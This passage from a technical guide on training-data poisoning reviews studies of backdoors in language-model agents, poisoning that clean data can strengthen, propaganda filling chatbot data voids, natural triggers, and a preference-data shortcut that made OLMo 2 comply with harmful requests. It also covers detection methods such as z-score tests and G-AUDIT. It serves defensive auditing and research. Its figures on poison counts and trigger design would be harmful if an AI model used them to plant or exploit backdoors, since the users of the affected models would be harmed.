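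Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder attack, which aimed to make a model carrying out tasks on a computer as an agent take a harmful action when it met the trigger. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put each model through a full round of clean later training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times Souly and colleagues' number, the largest model took the action on 1.4% of test prompts in a single run, even with 32 attempts at each prompt. With about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the training tokens, the same kind of attack succeeded on roughly 10% of prompts with an unusual trigger and more than 90% with an ordinary-looking one. The number of documents required therefore depends on both the behaviour and the trigger.

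Success in that study rose with model size, from 600 million to 4 billion parameters, but another follow-up found that larger models can lose more of the attack's effect in later training. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. When the planted text made up just 0.001% of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company 11 percentage points more often than a clean model did, but ordinary instruction training cut this gap to about 2 points. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift after this training, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

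These findings may not conflict, because the attacks had different aims. Hu and colleagues planted a response to a trigger that clean training data rarely or never contains, while Graf and colleagues planted an opinion on a subject that many other documents discuss. Both studies used small models, so neither justifies assuming that a large model is safe or that 250 documents will compromise it. Counting documents is still useful in an audit, because "less than 0.001% of the data" can describe either a harmless batch or a working backdoor.

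### Adding more clean data

The NSA's guidance recommends adding clean data to dilute poison. This should help against general degradation, where the poisoned share of the data matters. It should also help against false records about a topic if the new data covers the same topic, but it can backfire against a backdoor.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed this with the language model Qwen3-8B. They told one copy to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. After Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 clean lists, written by the original model for users with other names or no name, the fine-tuned copy gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael. It still answered other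 questions in English. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone didn't produce this effect.

They found a similar pattern in a small image classifier. They took 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to each, and labelled them all "7". After training, the classifier classified other digits with the patch as sevens 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4, without the patch, raised this to 60.5%. Adding as many clean pictures of different digits lowered it to 6.2%.

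Clarke and colleagues' explanation starts with an ambiguity in the poisoned data. The task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the training data doesn't show which of them goes with the hidden trait. Training favours small changes to the model, and linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change because the task is a much larger part of each example. An ordinary question that mentions Michael then has no effect. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their simplified model, the fraction of the trait that appears in response to the trigger is

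L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with exactly the same task. The constant a is the resistance to linking the trait to the task, and c, which is much larger, is the resistance to linking the trait to the trigger. With their illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

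The experiments mostly agree. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared, but in a test with a different planted behaviour, general instructions still strengthened the backdoor slightly. The formula also doesn't capture that, at very low poison shares, more clean data weakened the effect again. With enough poisoned examples, one of the two language models learned the backdoor without any clean data.

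Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models on poisoned data they made themselves and didn't test pretraining. Earlier studies they cite found that adding clean data either weakened a backdoor or had no effect on it. So their result shows that a developer can't rely on dilution with clean data, but not that dilution usually backfires.

If an attacker had planted a backdoor triggered by an order reference in the bank's data, more clean payments of the same type without that reference might help the model single out the reference. Clean payments with the reference would work against the backdoor, but the bank would have to know the trigger to find them. The result also makes it risky to judge a suspicious batch safe by training a model on that batch alone, because the harm may appear only when a model trains on the batch together with the rest of the data.

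### Data voids and the Pravda network

A *data void* is a subject on which a search finds little or no reliable information, so someone who publishes on it has few competitors. The best-known dispute about whether propagandists exploit data voids to influence chatbots concerns the Pravda network, about 150 Moscow-based websites that republish claims from Russian state media and similar sources.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread and reported that they repeated the claims 33% of the time. Sadeghi (2025), a NewsGuard editor, sets out the company's case in *AI and Data Voids*. Chatbots dealt well with events that many outlets had covered, such as the massacre in Bucha, but several repeated an invented story about the death of a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen. Almost nothing else online connected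 that name with the war. Sadeghi attributes such cases to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems, sometimes called "LLM grooming".

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got much lower figures. In April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, repeating each several times to account for chance. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim, 8% cited a Pravda site, and 1% did both. The citations appeared in answers to questions about obscure details that closely matched Pravda stories. They conclude that gaps in reliable coverage explain the citations better than manipulation does. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for grouping answers that flagged a claim as false with answers that repeated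 it.

The two headline figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the questions, chatbots and scoring all differed. The 5% figure has the clearer method. Easy questions can't explain the low result, since ten of the 13 were narrow, including five of NewsGuard's own. But the figure covers four chatbots on one day, and Gemini's rate was 13.5%.

The fact that Pravda citations appear on obscure questions is weaker evidence against manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would make these citations appear across all kinds of questions, but an attacker competing with the existing coverage of each topic would succeed first on obscure ones, where there is little to outweigh. A void and manipulation can also coexist. Alyukov and colleagues note that someone can create a void artificially, for example by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has had reason to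 discuss. Their results do support the narrower point that few people are likely to ask such questions, which matters for judging the harm.

Neither study shows that anyone poisoned training data. Many chatbots search the web while answering, so a chatbot can link to a Pravda article without having learned from it in training. A developer can check by asking the same questions with search turned off. If the false claim disappears, it probably came through search, and removing the source may help without retraining. That fix may not last, because in NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but repeated the same stories from other unreliable sites. If the claim remains, the model may have learned it in training, or it may just be repeating a false premise in the question. If the false story includes an invented name that appears nowhere else, the tester can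 help tell these apart by leaving the name out of the question and checking whether the model supplies it.

Voids can also occur in particular languages. NewsGuard found that chatbots did worse on news questions in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in other languages it tested. None of these languages lacks text, so the problem is presumably too little reliable coverage. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker may find it easier to saturate the available text in languages that have little of it, though they didn't measure this.

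### Counting coverage by class, topic and source

A coverage count starts with removing duplicates, since forty copies of one news report all depend on whoever wrote the original.

Counting the examples in each class is simple when the data has labels. The inspector should also count combinations, such as "fraud" with "gift card", because a class of reasonable size can contain a tiny group. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, so the inspector should start with those where someone would benefit from an error.

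Text usually has no topic labels, so the inspector needs a classifier to assign them, such as WebOrganizer, which Graf and colleagues used to sort web pages by topic. Broad topics can hide voids, however. The story about the Danish pilot would fall under a heading like "war" or "politics", which has millions of documents. The inspector should therefore also take specific questions that users might ask and count the documents that mention the names, products or places in them. For a chatbot that searches the web, the inspector has to repeat this count on the search results, since a topic can be well covered in the training data and badly covered online, or the reverse.

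Counting by source means using the column already added to the inventory to record how many independent sources cover each group and what share of the group's data the largest one supplies. Deciding which sources are independent takes some judgement, because 150 websites that republish the same stories are closer to one source than to 150.

The formula then turns each count into a rough price. For the bank's training set, it gives:

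| Group | Clean examples | False examples needed for a 20% share | Largest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate payments | 698,600 | 174,650 | The bank's records, 92% |
| All frauds | 1,400 | 350 | The bank's records, 92% |
| Frauds sent by the processor | 112 | 28 | The processor, 100% |
| Gift-card frauds | 14 | 4 | The processor, 85% |

The 20% threshold is an arbitrary yardstick for ranking groups. None of these studies establishes it as the point at which an attack succeeds, and a skilled attacker may need fewer records. The ranking is most useful alongside the inventory's figures on how much data each outsider can write. Four false records among the processor's 80,000 payments would equal more than a quarter of the genuine gift-card frauds. If the bank found another 14 genuine cases elsewhere, the number of false records needed to reach 20% would rise only from four to seven, but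 the processor's share of the genuine cases would fall from 85% to about 43%.

We can't use the table to estimate how much effort a backdoor would take. If no genuine payment contains the attacker's order reference, no clean examples counteract the backdoor, however many payments the bank collects.

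## How misleading patterns in clean data can serve as triggers

An attacker who invents an order reference as a trigger has to get it into the training data. That step is unnecessary if the clean data already contains a pattern that has the same effect on the model. For instance, the bank's model might have learned from the processor's missing pence that round amounts suggest fraud. A thief who works this out can steal £199.37 instead of £200, and the model will score the payment as less suspicious.

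To a learning algorithm, the planted order reference and the missing pence are the same kind of thing, a feature that predicts a label.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, show this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures without changing the "cat" label. Adding a hat to a picture from another class then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". This is clean-label poisoning with a trigger that already appears in ImageNet, though rarely. They also found a trigger without changing the dataset. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model answer "tennis ball", which is one of ImageNet's classes. They cite a similar finding for CIFAR-10, where adding antlers to other pictures makes models more likely to answer "deer".

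The hat is the most troubling of these examples because it has no bearing on its label. The label "tennis ball" is accurate for a picture that contains one, and antlers are fair evidence of a deer. But someone could use any of the three to change a model's prediction with a small addition to the picture.

### The indistinguishability argument

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data. Many backdoor detection methods borrow from robust statistics, where a share 1 − ε of the examples comes from a known distribution and an adversary chooses the rest. Statisticians can recognise outliers in that setting because they know the distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs, so there is no general standard for judging hats on cats more suspicious than water behind waterbirds.

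Two datasets could be identical byte for byte even if the cat pictures with hats came from owners who dressed up their pets in one and from an attacker in the other. A detector that uses only the data must classify both datasets the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

Khaddaj and colleagues offer examples rather than a formal proof. They also go through existing defences and find that each relies on an assumption that can fail:

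| What the defence assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the model's internal representation | An attacker who knows the defence can make examples that blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a particular form | A hat is larger but still looks natural |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | Clean-label examples can fit in with the clean data |
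| The model can do well using only features that have more examples than the attacker controls | Many useful features appear in only a few examples |

The last assumption fails for rare classes in particular. If no set of 50 records can change a model's answer, the bank's 14 examples of gift-card fraud can't change it either.

### Feature support and strength

To compare triggers with other features, Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature φ as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a hat" or "the amount is round". Its *support*, Φ(S), is the set of examples in the training set S that have the property. For a planted trigger, the support includes all the poisoned examples and any clean ones that contain the trigger.

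*Strength* measures how much one more example with the feature changes the model. To define it, they imagine training many models on random subsets of the data. Let f(z; S′) be the output on example z of a model trained on subset S′, measured by how strongly the model favours z's label over the alternatives. Then

g(k) = the average of f(z; S′) over examples z in Φ(S) and subsets S′ that leave out z and contain exactly k examples with the feature,

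s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A feature's output, g, is the model's output on pictures with that feature, given how many training examples contain it. Its strength, s, is the change in g per added example. Another photograph of a rare dog breed tends to have a large effect on how well a model recognises that breed, while another photograph with some grass in it hardly matters. Suppose g rises from −3 with no examples to +2 with 20 (invented figures). The average strength is then 0.25 per example, and the model starts to favour the label somewhere within that range. For a trigger, the curve g therefore shows how many poisoned examples an attacker needs, although drawing it takes a great deal of computing. Khaddaj and colleagues planted a red square in 1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures, relabelled those pictures, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The output on pictures with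 the square rose steadily as the training set included more of them, while the output on clean pictures stayed flat.

They then assume that a planted trigger is the strongest feature among those with equally large support, and build a detector on this assumption. They reason that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so there would be no reason to single out the planted one. The assumption held in seven of eight test attacks. In the eighth, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, and models trained on half of the dataset had learned the trigger so completely that one more example of it had no effect. Its measured strength was therefore close to zero, and ranking examples by strength separated the poisoned from the clean ones with a score of only 60.9, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When the models were trained on 30% of the data instead, the score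 rose to 99.3.

A shortcut's strength depends on where along the curve someone measures it. A shortcut supported by thousands of examples may have almost no strength at that point and still determine many of the model's answers.

### What provenance and knowledge of the task add

According to this argument, no detector can find every planted trigger in every dataset from the data alone. A detector could still work when its assumptions hold, and an inspector usually knows more than the data shows.

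Provenance can distinguish the two imaginary datasets. An attack is a serious possibility if one account uploaded every cat with a hat on the same afternoon, but it would have been much harder to arrange if the pictures came from 400 unrelated people over ten years. The bank could check whether the pence disappeared when the processor updated its software or only from a single edited batch. But if an employee plants false records through the usual channel, the log entry will look ordinary. Even a complete and accurate history doesn't make the model safe, because a thief who steals £199.37 still benefits from the missing pence when the processor hasn't tampered with the data.

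Someone who knows the task can judge that a hat shouldn't predict "cat". The developer can then weaken the link by adding pictures of hats on other animals, without first finding out whether anyone planted it.

Intent still affects what the developer should do next. A careless import calls for a software fix, but after an attack the developer should recheck everything from the same source, because someone who planted one pattern may have planted others.

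### Natural backdoors in normally trained models

Tennis balls and antlers are isolated examples. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, systematically looked for natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet, most of them image or text classifiers. They used 20 known types of planted backdoor as templates and searched each model for a trigger of the same form. The search adjusts a candidate trigger until the model assigns most inputs containing it to a chosen class, with a penalty that rises steeply if the trigger gets too large. They counted a trigger only if it was no larger than its planted counterpart.

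Researchers found 315 natural backdoors, which are triggers that work in a model even though nobody poisoned its training data. Every model they tested had at least one. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the image made the model assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to the chosen class. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed one text classifier's prediction for 90% of them. Most types of planted backdoor had natural counterparts. WaNet, which subtly warps the whole image, was an exception. Its natural counterparts worked only 31.5% of the time on average in CIFAR-10 models.

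To find out where the triggers come from, Tao and colleagues built four of them using three CIFAR-10 models and tested them on five others with different architectures. Most still worked more than 70% of the time. The weakest changed the classification of about half the test images on some models, compared with 10% for random guessing. The models had little in common besides their training data, which suggests that the dataset was the main cause and that changes to the architecture or training procedure mattered less.

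An optimiser produced the 315 triggers, and a patch it designs may not resemble anything in the training pictures, so the figure isn't a count of misleading correlations. The definition also requires that a person would classify the altered picture as before, but the search uses a numerical measure of change instead, and people weren't asked to check every picture. One type of trigger replaces half the picture with part of another image and succeeds 99.95% of the time, which Tao and colleagues call unsurprising. Their results show that a model can be easy to steer without poisoning, but they are weaker evidence about which patterns an inspector could have found in the data.

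Research on models that analyse computer code comes closer to that. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for natural backdoors in 44 combinations of model, task and target, and found them widespread. The triggers are ordinary names in code, such as variable names, which can be correlated with a label in the training set. Chen and colleagues identify such dataset bias as one cause and found that the training procedure had little effect. Natural triggers were less effective than planted ones, but inputs containing them were more thoroughly mixed with clean inputs in the model's internal representation, which makes those inputs harder to pick out. Triggers also carried over between models trained on the same dataset, so an attacker who can't inspect a model could look for triggers in a substitute.

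### Everyday objects as planted triggers

*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) uses "natural" in another sense. Its triggers are objects that happened to be in existing photographs, but the researchers planted the backdoors by changing the labels. To study physical triggers without taking thousands of photographs, they searched the ImageNet and Open Images collections for objects that often appear alongside others.

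The researchers represented each collection as a network of objects, with the line between two objects weighted by how many pictures show both. An object with many heavy lines, such as jeans, is a candidate trigger. They then chose classes that often appear with the trigger but rarely with each other, so that the model wouldn't confuse one of them with the trigger. In ImageNet, jeans could serve as a trigger for mopeds, Siberian huskies and photocopiers, among other things. A chain-link fence worked for tigers and pickup trucks, and a doormat for several breeds of dog. Each class had at least 200 pictures without the trigger and 50 with it.

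The researchers took pictures that contained the trigger, relabelled them as a target class, and made them 20% of the training data. On average across three triggers from Open Images, the models assigned 68% of new pictures with the trigger to the target class. They correctly classified 72% of pictures without it, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor. A careful developer could notice the seven-point drop, and 20% is a large share of the training data to poison.

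Four published defences did badly on these models. Neural Cleanse identified the target class in only 16% of models. The best of the others found about 65% of the poisoned pictures, but retraining without the flagged pictures lowered the attack's success by only 4%. These defences had mostly dealt with patterns added to a picture afterwards, whereas every pixel here was genuine.

A labelling contractor could plant a backdoor by mislabelling pictures that share some everyday object. Checking the pictures for signs of editing wouldn't reveal the backdoor, which is a reason to have a second person label a sample.

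### False alarms in the TrojAI programme

If clean models have natural triggers, a test for planted ones may raise false alarms. The largest body of evidence on this comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Over a series of rounds, evaluators gave research teams sets of models, some clean and some with planted backdoors (which the programme calls trojans), and scored how well the teams' detectors told them apart. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the results.

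The evaluators looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds, and 1% to 3% in the other three. When several independently built detectors make the same mistake, the cause may lie in the model. The misjudged models had often gone through more adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on slightly distorted inputs to make it more robust. Some rounds also showed a pattern in the training data. In one round, half of the misjudged models were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, although the round used 11 collections.

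This could mean that the grocery reviews contain patterns that work as triggers, or just that the detectors worked poorly on an unusual dataset. Reese and colleagues leave both explanations open. The links didn't appear in every round, and many models with the same settings caused no false alarms.

In a more direct test, the evaluators optimised small patches to fool models that classify traffic signs, much as Tao and colleagues had done. On some poisoned models, the search produced the planted trigger itself. Excluding those cases, clean and poisoned models were about equally easy to fool. No small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities were real but weaker, and that they didn't distort the programme's scores.

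That conclusion may not apply to the other rounds. Detectors had widely misjudged only one of the 108 clean models in the traffic-sign round, so that round was a poor place to look for the cause of false alarms. The models also had varying degrees of protection against distorted inputs, which may partly explain why the patches did worse than those of Tao and colleagues.

Reese and colleagues also describe how a natural trigger might work outside a competition. A model that classifies aerial photographs could learn that football pitches go with schools, since few military bases in the training data have one. An army could then build a pitch on its base to make the model misclassify it. This case is hypothetical, but they tested a way to look for similar weaknesses in a real dataset of over a million satellite images. They took one class at a time, split its images in two by some incidental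 attribute, such as cloud cover or time of day, and compared the model's error rates:

z = (p − p′) / √( p̄ (1 − p̄) (1/n + 1/n′) )

Here p and p′ are the error rates in the two groups, n and n′ are the numbers of images in them, and p̄ is the error rate of both groups together. The further z is from zero, the harder it is to explain the difference by chance. For the same difference in error rates, smaller groups give a z closer to zero. For military facilities, comparing images taken between eight and nine o'clock with the rest gave a z of −14.3. A group of neighbouring map zones gave −15.5.

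These scores are somewhat inflated because the evaluators tried many ways of splitting the images and kept the most extreme result, though chance alone is unlikely to produce values this large. The method also assumes that the attributes are independent. If they aren't, the hour may matter only because satellites photographed certain regions at that time. A high score shows where errors are concentrated, but someone still has to work out whether an attacker could create those conditions.

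The programme's final report describes the problem of natural vulnerabilities as overcome in its chapter on lessons learned, but its list of future work includes finding reliable ways to distinguish them from malicious trojans. The second assessment seems better supported, given how limited the tests were.

### A harmful shortcut in OLMo 2

The TrojAI chapter on natural trojans in language models mainly examines models with planted triggers. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) gives a better example of an unplanned trigger, found in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from AllenAI. The model normally refused harmful requests, but it complied about 7% of the time when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Almost any added instruction had a similar effect, including one to answer in formal English.

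The behaviour appeared during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected. Before this stage, the model almost never complied, with or without the added instruction. AllenAI built its dataset of 378,341 pairs by collecting answers from 20 language models and having GPT-4o grade them. The accepted answer was the one with the highest grade, and the rejected answer was chosen at random from the rest.

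Xiao and Aranguri found the problem without specifically looking for it. They compared a sample of training pairs with changes in the model's answers to real users' prompts, and grouped those that matched. Some groups were harmless, such as one in which the model had started putting titles in bold. In another, the model had started to comply with harmful requests that contained detailed instructions.

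They then traced this behaviour to individual pairs using the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Let ā(p, r) be the average activations over answer r to prompt p, measured in the model as it was *before* preference training. For a prompt to which the model's answer changed from r₀ to r₁, the change in behaviour is

v = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀).

For a training pair d with accepted answer r⁺ and rejected answer r⁻, the direction in which the pair pushes the model is

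v_d = ā(p_d, r⁺) − ā(p_d, r⁻).

Each pair's score is the cosine similarity of v and v_d, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Xiao and Aranguri averaged v over 150 prompts that showed the behaviour and ranked all the pairs by score. As a check, they added the averaged v to the activations of the earlier model. The model then complied with up to 29% of harmful requests that had an added instruction, but its behaviour hardly changed on harmful requests without one.

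Many of the top-ranked pairs were harmful requests in which the accepted answer complied and the rejected answer refused. To test whether these pairs caused the behaviour, the researchers changed the data, repeated the preference training and measured harmful answers on 120 prompts with added instructions:

| Change to the preference data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% |
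| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.86% |
| Switch accepted and rejected in 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% |
| Switch accepted and rejected in the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.66% |

Random removals of different sizes gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%, so differences of about a point may be noise, but removing the top-ranked pairs had a much larger effect. Removal didn't measurably harm the model's mathematics or its ability to follow instructions, but switching 30,000 pairs lowered its mathematics score from 72.5% to about 68%, whichever pairs the researchers chose. The experiment is good evidence that the pairs contributed to the behaviour, but it doesn't show why an added instruction makes such a difference, and it covers only one behaviour in one family of models.

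A natural trigger that works 7.63% of the time is weak compared with the planted ones in TrojAI, but an attacker can often try again. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten tries would succeed about 55% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some prompts will fail every time. Ordinary safety tests could easily miss such a trigger, since they tend to use harmful requests without added instructions.

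The pairs couldn't show whether the contamination was accidental, since an attacker who wanted this behaviour might have submitted very similar ones. The record of how AllenAI made the dataset suggests that it was accidental. That record also helped with the repair. Some of the 20 source models had supplied far more than their share of the top-ranked answers, and removing everything from the four most over-represented models lowered the harmful rate to 2.33%, or to 1.17% with a different way of scoring the pairs.

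Tracing by activations cost about $30 but requires a model that has already learned the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri also had a language model rate the toxicity of each answer, then ranked the pairs by how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. This cost about $500. Removing the top 3,000 pairs lowered the harmful rate to 3.48%, while removing the same number chosen by activations lowered it to 5.13%. The toxicity check needs only the answers, so AllenAI could have run it before training if someone had thought to look for harmful answers marked as accepted.

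## Searching a dataset for misleading patterns before training

A toxicity check looks for one known problem. An inspector with no particular suspicion has to search through many possible patterns, most of them harmless. The search has four steps:

1. *List candidate features.* These can be words, columns in a table, objects in a picture, or facts from the source inventory, such as who supplied a record and when. An empty field counts as a feature too.
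2. *Measure how strongly each feature is linked to the label.*
3. *Check whether a model can read the feature from its inputs.* The bank might not tell its model which processor sent a payment, but the missing pence would give the processor away.
4. *Have a person judge whether the link belongs to the task.*

The order saves effort, because counting is cheap, training models costs more, and few people know the task well enough for the last step.

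### The z-score test

For a simple feature, such as a word, the second step only requires counting. Suppose the word occurs in n examples. Let p₀ be the share of all examples that have a certain label, and p̂ the share among the n examples with the word. Then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀ (1 − p₀) / n )

The denominator is the typical size of a chance difference between p̂ and p₀, so z shows how many times larger the actual difference is. In a set of film reviews of which half are positive, a word that appears in 400 reviews would typically be off by √(0.25/400) = 0.025. If 300 of the 400 are positive, the difference is 0.25 and z is 10. Other words in the same reviews might give these results:

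| Reviews with the word | Positive | Share positive | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 75% | 10 |
| 16 | 12 | 75% | 2 |
| 16 | 16 | 100% | 4 |
| 10,000 | 5,200 | 52% | 4 |

The last two words have the same z, although one predicts the label perfectly and the other barely at all. A high z means chance is a poor explanation for the link, but the link may still be weak, so the inspector should also look at p̂.

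### Rare triggers and thousands of features

With balanced labels, z can't exceed √n, and it equals √n only if every example with the feature has the same label. A trigger in 16 records therefore has a z of at most 4, however reliably it predicts the label.

That might still stand out if the inspector were testing one word, but a text dataset has thousands. Suppose 10,000 words each appear in 16 reviews and none is related to the label. About 770 of them will still have a z of at least 2 in either direction by chance. A word whose 16 reviews all have the same label is much rarer. The probability is 2/2¹⁶ per word, so the inspector would expect only about 0.3 such words among the 10,000.

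A common correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. If the inspector accepts a 5% risk over all 10,000 words, a word has to appear in at least 19 reviews to be flagged, even if all of them have the same label. With only 50 candidates, 11 reviews would be enough. Shortening the list before counting therefore helps, for example by testing only the fields that an outside supplier can write to.

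Unbalanced labels cause a bigger problem, which the bank would face immediately. Suppose an attacker has planted 50 payments with a certain order reference, all labelled "legitimate". Since 99.8% of payments have that label, z is only 0.3. The attacker would have to plant about 8,000 such payments for z to reach 4. For the rare label, fraud, the test is far too sensitive. If a merchant appears in the data only once and that payment is a fraud, the merchant gets a z of 22, although one payment in 500 is a fraud. The formula assumes that n is large enough for chance differences to follow a bell curve, which isn't true here. An exact test would give the right probability, 0.2%.

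But an exact test wouldn't find the 50 planted payments. To find them, the bank could run the test only on payments its older system flagged as suspicious. If half of those are frauds and the 50 planted payments are among them, their z rises to 7.

### The test on poisoned text

In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for planted triggers using z-scores, which other researchers had applied to accidental correlations. They poisoned 20% of the training examples in four text datasets, including SST-2, a set of 67,349 film-review excerpts labelled positive or negative. One attack inserted rare strings such as "mb", another a whole sentence ("I watched this movie" in SST-2), and the last rewrote each text to fit an unusual grammatical template.

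They then computed z for every word and removed the examples containing extreme outliers, which they defined as words more than 18 standard deviations from the average z. The cut-off has to be high because words like "excellent" have large z-scores in clean reviews too. Across the four datasets, the results were:

| Trigger | Poisoned examples missed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Rare strings | 0% | 0–3.6% |
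| Inserted sentence | 0% | 0.3–24.6% |
| Grammatical template | 0.5–25.9% | 1.1–26.5% |

Filtering with this test worked even when He and colleagues used common words as triggers in two of the datasets, cutting the attack's success from over 99% to less than 10%. It also caught most of the texts rewritten to fit a sentence template, probably because such sentences overuse words such as "when" and "if". The template was hardest to detect in AG News, a set of news articles, where the word test missed a quarter of the poisoned examples.

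They also computed z-scores for grammatical structures, using a parser to find each word's position in its sentence. Combining the two tests lowered the share of poisoned articles missed in AG News to 7.2%. But that left about 1,600 of them, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. The combined test also discarded about a third of the training data on average, including the poison it caught, though the models' accuracy on clean text hardly changed.

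How well the search works depends heavily on which features it counts. The attack with rare strings succeeded every time when the search counted pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words. A string inserted at a random position has different neighbours in each text, so presumably no pair occurred often enough to stand out. The experiments didn't include triggers based on writing style, which may not show up in any of these counts.

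They also did not test poisoning rates below 1%, which in SST-2 is more than 670 examples. At that rate, the word test missed 17% of the examples with the grammatical template, and the attack worked 38% of the time, compared with 76% without filtering and 17% for a model that had never been poisoned. Smaller attacks may escape detection altogether. Z-scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1, so with balanced labels a trigger would have to appear in at least 324 examples to reach the cut-off of 18. The 250 documents that were enough for an attack in Souly and colleagues' experiments would be too few to reach that cut-off. An inspector could lower it, but would then have to review many more ordinary words by hand.

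### G-AUDIT and medical data

Some misleading features describe how a record was made, such as the camera or clinic used, and may not appear in the model's inputs. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduces G-AUDIT, a method that looks for these features by giving each recorded attribute two scores.

*Utility* is how much an attribute A reveals about the label Y. It is based on their mutual information,

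I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | A) is what remains once A is known. After an adjustment for the number of categories, it runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (the attribute determines the label).

*Detectability* is how well a model can predict the attribute from the input. The inspector trains a small model to predict A, runs it on records that weren't used in training, and measures the mutual information between the predictions and the true values. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high. For example, a model can use the clinic as a shortcut only if the clinic can be identified from the input and is linked to the diagnosis.

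Detectability can be misleading if the model predicts the attribute from the disease. For example, if one clinic sees most of the cancer patients, a model could predict the clinic by detecting cancer, even if the clinic left no trace in the image. To prevent this, Drenkow and colleagues train separate models on the malignant and benign cases. They don't split the data by label when the inputs help cause the label, as when a patient's condition leads to death. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, so splitting the data by outcome would create a link between injury and disease that doesn't otherwise exist.

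They applied G-AUDIT to a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, which doctors had diagnosed and the researchers grouped as malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
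| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes with the highest utility concern how the photograph was taken, so an audit that covered only age, sex and skin colour would have missed them. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that these attributes are proxies for the camera or the clinic. All the images had been resized to the same dimensions before the test, so the models must have picked up other traces of the original size.

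A utility of 0.05 looks small, so they also estimated how much damage it could do. They added an artificial mark that a model couldn't overlook, varied how often it agreed with the label, and tested the models on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. When the mark's utility matched that of the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing. This estimate is pessimistic for accidental bias, because hospitals are unlikely to reverse every correlation, but an attacker who controls the feature could do so.

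In two of three tasks that involved recognising stigmatising language about patients in medical notes, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex. This doesn't rule out racial bias in the dataset, because about 95% of the children's department's patients were Black. A model that learns to recognise the department therefore also learns something about race.

### Missing values as shortcuts

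The third dataset contained 34,386 intensive care patient records, with 40 features for predicting which patients would die. Many of the most detectable potential shortcuts were missing values. If nobody had recorded a patient's temperature, the table contained a negative number as a placeholder, which a model can easily detect.

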